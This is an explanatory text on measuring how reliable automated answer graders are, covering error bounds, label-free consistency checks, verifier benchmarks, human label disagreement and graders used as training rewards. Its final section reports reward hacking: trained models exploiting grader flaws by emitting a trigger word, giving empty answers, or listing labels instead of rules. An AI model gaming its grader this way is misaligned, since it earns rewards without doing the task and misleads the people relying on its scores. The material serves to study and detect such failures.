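An overall figure such as AUROC can also mislead when a grader's score decides which answers a person will review, because it averages over every possible amount of reviewing, including impractical amounts. Gulati and Wunder compared two such scores for one model's answers to school mathematics problems, one from the model's own verdict and the other from its internal activations. The scores' AUROCs were 0.873 and 0.858, too close to show which was better. But a reviewer who could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores would find 30.8% of the errors using the first score and 40.2% using the second.

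### What zero errors proves

If a grader wrongly accepts a share e of non-matching pairs, the chance that it makes no mistake on n independent pairs is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A grader with a true error rate of 3% has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of passing 100 trials without an error. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 error-free trials therefore rule out an error rate of 3%, but not rates up to about 2.95%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n error-free trials is 3/n, so it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. SemantEq made no errors on 50 constructed pairs, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

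The trials must also be independent, and several answers to one question usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. The usual formula for effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 8 / 4.71, so those eight answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred questions with one answer each therefore make a better test than thirteen questions with eight answers each.

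### Checks that need no labels

Some mistakes show up without anyone labelling a pair, because the grader's verdicts conflict with each other or with a change whose effect we know:

| Check | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | "Warsaw" / "Warszawa" becomes "Warszawa" / "Warsaw" | The verdict stays the same |
| Reword one answer | "Warsaw" becomes "the city of Warsaw" | The verdict stays the same |
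| Change a number | "in 1867" becomes "in 1876" | "Same" becomes "different" |
| Add a negation | "The drug is safe" becomes "The drug is not safe" | "Same" becomes "different" |
| Change a quantifier | "Every prime above 2 is odd" becomes "Some prime above 2 is odd" | "Same" becomes "different" |
| Follow a chain | A is the same as B, and B as C | A is the same as C |

The swap test is common for graders that choose the better of two answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) defines the swap error as the share of cases in which swapping the answers produces an inconsistent verdict. "A is better" should become "B is better", and a tie should stay a tie. A grader that judges whether two answers express the same content should give the same verdict in either order. The test doesn't suit a one-way standard such as Bulian and colleagues' answer equivalence, under which swapping "Warsaw" and "16 Freta Street,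 Warsaw" *should* change the verdict.

Rewording tests have exposed large faults in rule-based graders. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, a fault the number test would catch.

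For the chain test, *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation when a grader calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie, but not A and C. When the grader judges sameness instead, a violation usually means that at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, but it does not show which one. If the standard allows a tolerance, a violation does not show an error. For example, a rule that accepts numbers within 2% of each other correctly matches 100 with 101.5 and 101.5 with 103, but not 100 with 103.

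A grader can pass most of these checks and still be useless. One that always outputs "same" passes the swap, rewording and chain tests. One that outputs "same" whenever two statements have the same truth value also passes them, and it detects any edit that makes a true statement false. It fails on the quantifier example because both sentences are true. Some of the edits should therefore change a true statement into a different true statement, such as "5 is prime" into "7 is prime".

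### Benchmarks of answer checkers

Since 2025, several groups have published labelled pairs for testing graders that compare a model's response with a reference answer. The pairs mostly cover mathematics, reasoning and short factual answers.

For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled selected question-response pairs twice with different prompts, and people then labelled every pair in the two test sets. The researchers also added variants, such as equivalent forms of a mathematical answer. They trained small graders on part of the data. On the first test set, the best of these reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for GPT-4o. On the second, which included unfamiliar datasets and models, the best small grader reached 96.7% and GPT-4o reached 96.2%.

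One result from the second set shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a grader. A rule-based checker called DeepSeek Math Verify had an accuracy of 79.8% on mathematics but an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 11.7%. These figures imply that it correctly accepted only about 1.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o's figures imply that about a fifth of the pairs matched, so a grader that rejected every pair would also have been about 80% accurate.

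Yan and colleagues made two test sets, VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. For VerifyBench, 22 models answered questions from 41 sources, and people labelled a selection of the answers. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers produced about 1.45 million answers, had five language models grade them, and kept the answers on which those five split three to two. People then labelled these answers, and of the 1,000 that remained, 291 were correct and 709 were wrong.

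Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also selected cases by disagreement in *CompassVerifier*, starting from more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models. They dropped every case on which three small models agreed, then had a larger model grade the rest with several prompts. Cases that got the same verdict with every prompt became training data. People labelled the remainder, most of which went into the test set. This benchmark is also called VerifierBench but is unrelated to the 2026 one. Dropping the agreed cases saves a lot of labelling, but it also removes any case on which all three small models made the same mistake.

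The table compares accuracy on these sets. GPT-4o's figures come from two slightly different versions of the model.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| xVerify, 8B | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
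| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% | not reported |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard. Exact match does no better, and GPT-4o does barely better. The set is also unusually hard for the five models that helped select it, because at most three of them were right about any case. Their average accuracy therefore could not be much above 60%, and it was 60.6%. Scores on such a set are useful for ranking other graders, but they don't estimate how often a grader errs on ordinary answers.

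AutoVerifier, the newest entry, combines a language model with short programs. Zhao and colleagues ran a grader on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its recurring errors, and wrote a rule for each group. They turned a rule into a program only if it caused no new errors when they reran the examples. The programs grade the cases they cover and GPT-5.4 Mini grades the rest, which cut calls to that model by 32%. They report beating earlier graders "by a large margin", but the best earlier system, a small model that can run calculations, came within about three answers in 2,000 of AutoVerifier on VerifyBench, where it scored 96.6%, and about five in 1,000 on VerifyBench-Hard, where it scored 91.9%.

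These benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a grader compares content, because most of their wrong answers are false. A grader that could solve every problem would hardly need the reference answers. The model Qwen3-32B scored 78.9% on VerifyBench without references, compared with 95.8% with them. Some wrong answers are true, however. Liu and colleagues note that a grader should reject an equivalent formula when the task is to simplify an expression. For example, a model asked to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) might repeat the expression, which equals the right answer but doesn't answer the question. None of the benchmarks reports a separate error rate for such cases.

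### When human labellers disagree

A perfect grader will seem to make mistakes wherever the labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels are wrong, it will score 97%, so a difference of a fraction of a point between two graders means very little.

One VerifyBench-Hard example shows how difficult labelling can be. The question asks whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, yes or no, and the reference is "no". The model replied, "No, the context does not provide enough information". This reply is labelled "correct", presumably because it begins with "no". But it means that we can't tell whether the team had sufficient resources, not that the team lacked them.

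The labellers for VerifyBench saw a model's suggested label beside each answer, which may have influenced them, whereas those for VerifyBench-Hard did not. They could also skip answers they were unsure about. Liu and colleagues left out numerical answers when it was unclear how close was close enough. Leaving out these answers gives cleaner labels but removes borderline cases that a grader will meet in use.

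People are not fully consistent even with themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions, and their preferences often conflicted, especially on the harder questions. Choosing the better answer is more subjective than judging whether two answers say the same thing, so this result may overstate the inconsistency in content grading. In the legal study, the two raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, although both helped write the paper.

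A test should therefore report how often the first two labellers agreed, and show the grader's errors separately for the pairs they disagreed on. A panel of language models is a weak substitute for human labellers, because models tend to make the same mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

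Disagreement can also point to a faulty reference. The coding-agent study found 28 defects in its own graders, including 24 that caused false rejections and 2 that caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They discovered one defect because three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had used a scale factor the task never mentioned. Models can share an error, so their agreement is a reason to check the reference but doesn't prove it wrong.

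### Graders as training rewards

Many developers now train models with a grader's verdicts. The model writes several answers to a question, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In a common method, the program then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the grader accepts one answer in four, that answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. If it accepted the wrong one, training reinforces a wrong answer and discourages any correct ones beside it. If it rejects all four, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing, even if one answer was right.

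When errors strike at random, theory predicts that learning slows in proportion to

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

which is the balanced score from the legal example on a scale up to 1. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on one set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based grader had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, for a J of about 0.90. A language model grader had 16.2% and 33.6%, for a J of about 0.50.

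Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so J is not a reliable guide for every model.

False acceptances may do more harm than false rejections. In another experiment, on programming, the model scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, with J at 0.3 in both conditions. It scored 20.8 with no grading errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says its training runs don't settle which error is worse, because a fair comparison would need similar answers and a change that affected only one kind of error.

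The greatest damage comes from false acceptances that a model can learn to cause. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the grader accept any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with this grader got 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate grader. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Ordinary graders also have such flaws. When one language model was used to grade mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

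A model can also learn to give the right result without the right content. One benchmark asks for a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but its checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A grader that accepted any true statement would score "somewhere in the northern hemisphere" as high as "Warsaw", which would presumably teach a model to prefer safe, vague answers.

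False rejections harm a model's training less dramatically. In the study that audited 226,000 rejections, most wrongly rejected answers differed from the reference in language, format or notation. A model trained with the original rule-based grader scored 51.8, and one trained with those rejections corrected scored 54.5.

Scores on a labelled test set seem to predict how useful a grader is for training. Yan and colleagues trained a small model with five different graders, and two that did well on VerifyBench (92.0% and 94.8%) produced clear gains in mathematics. They report that weaker graders can make the model worse. Five graders are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

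A grader's error rates can also change as the model improves. One grader that worked without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured the change directly during training. A developer could measure it by labelling a fresh sample of the model's answers at intervals and comparing those labels with the rewards. If the rewards keep rising while the share of correct answers doesn't, the model has probably learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.
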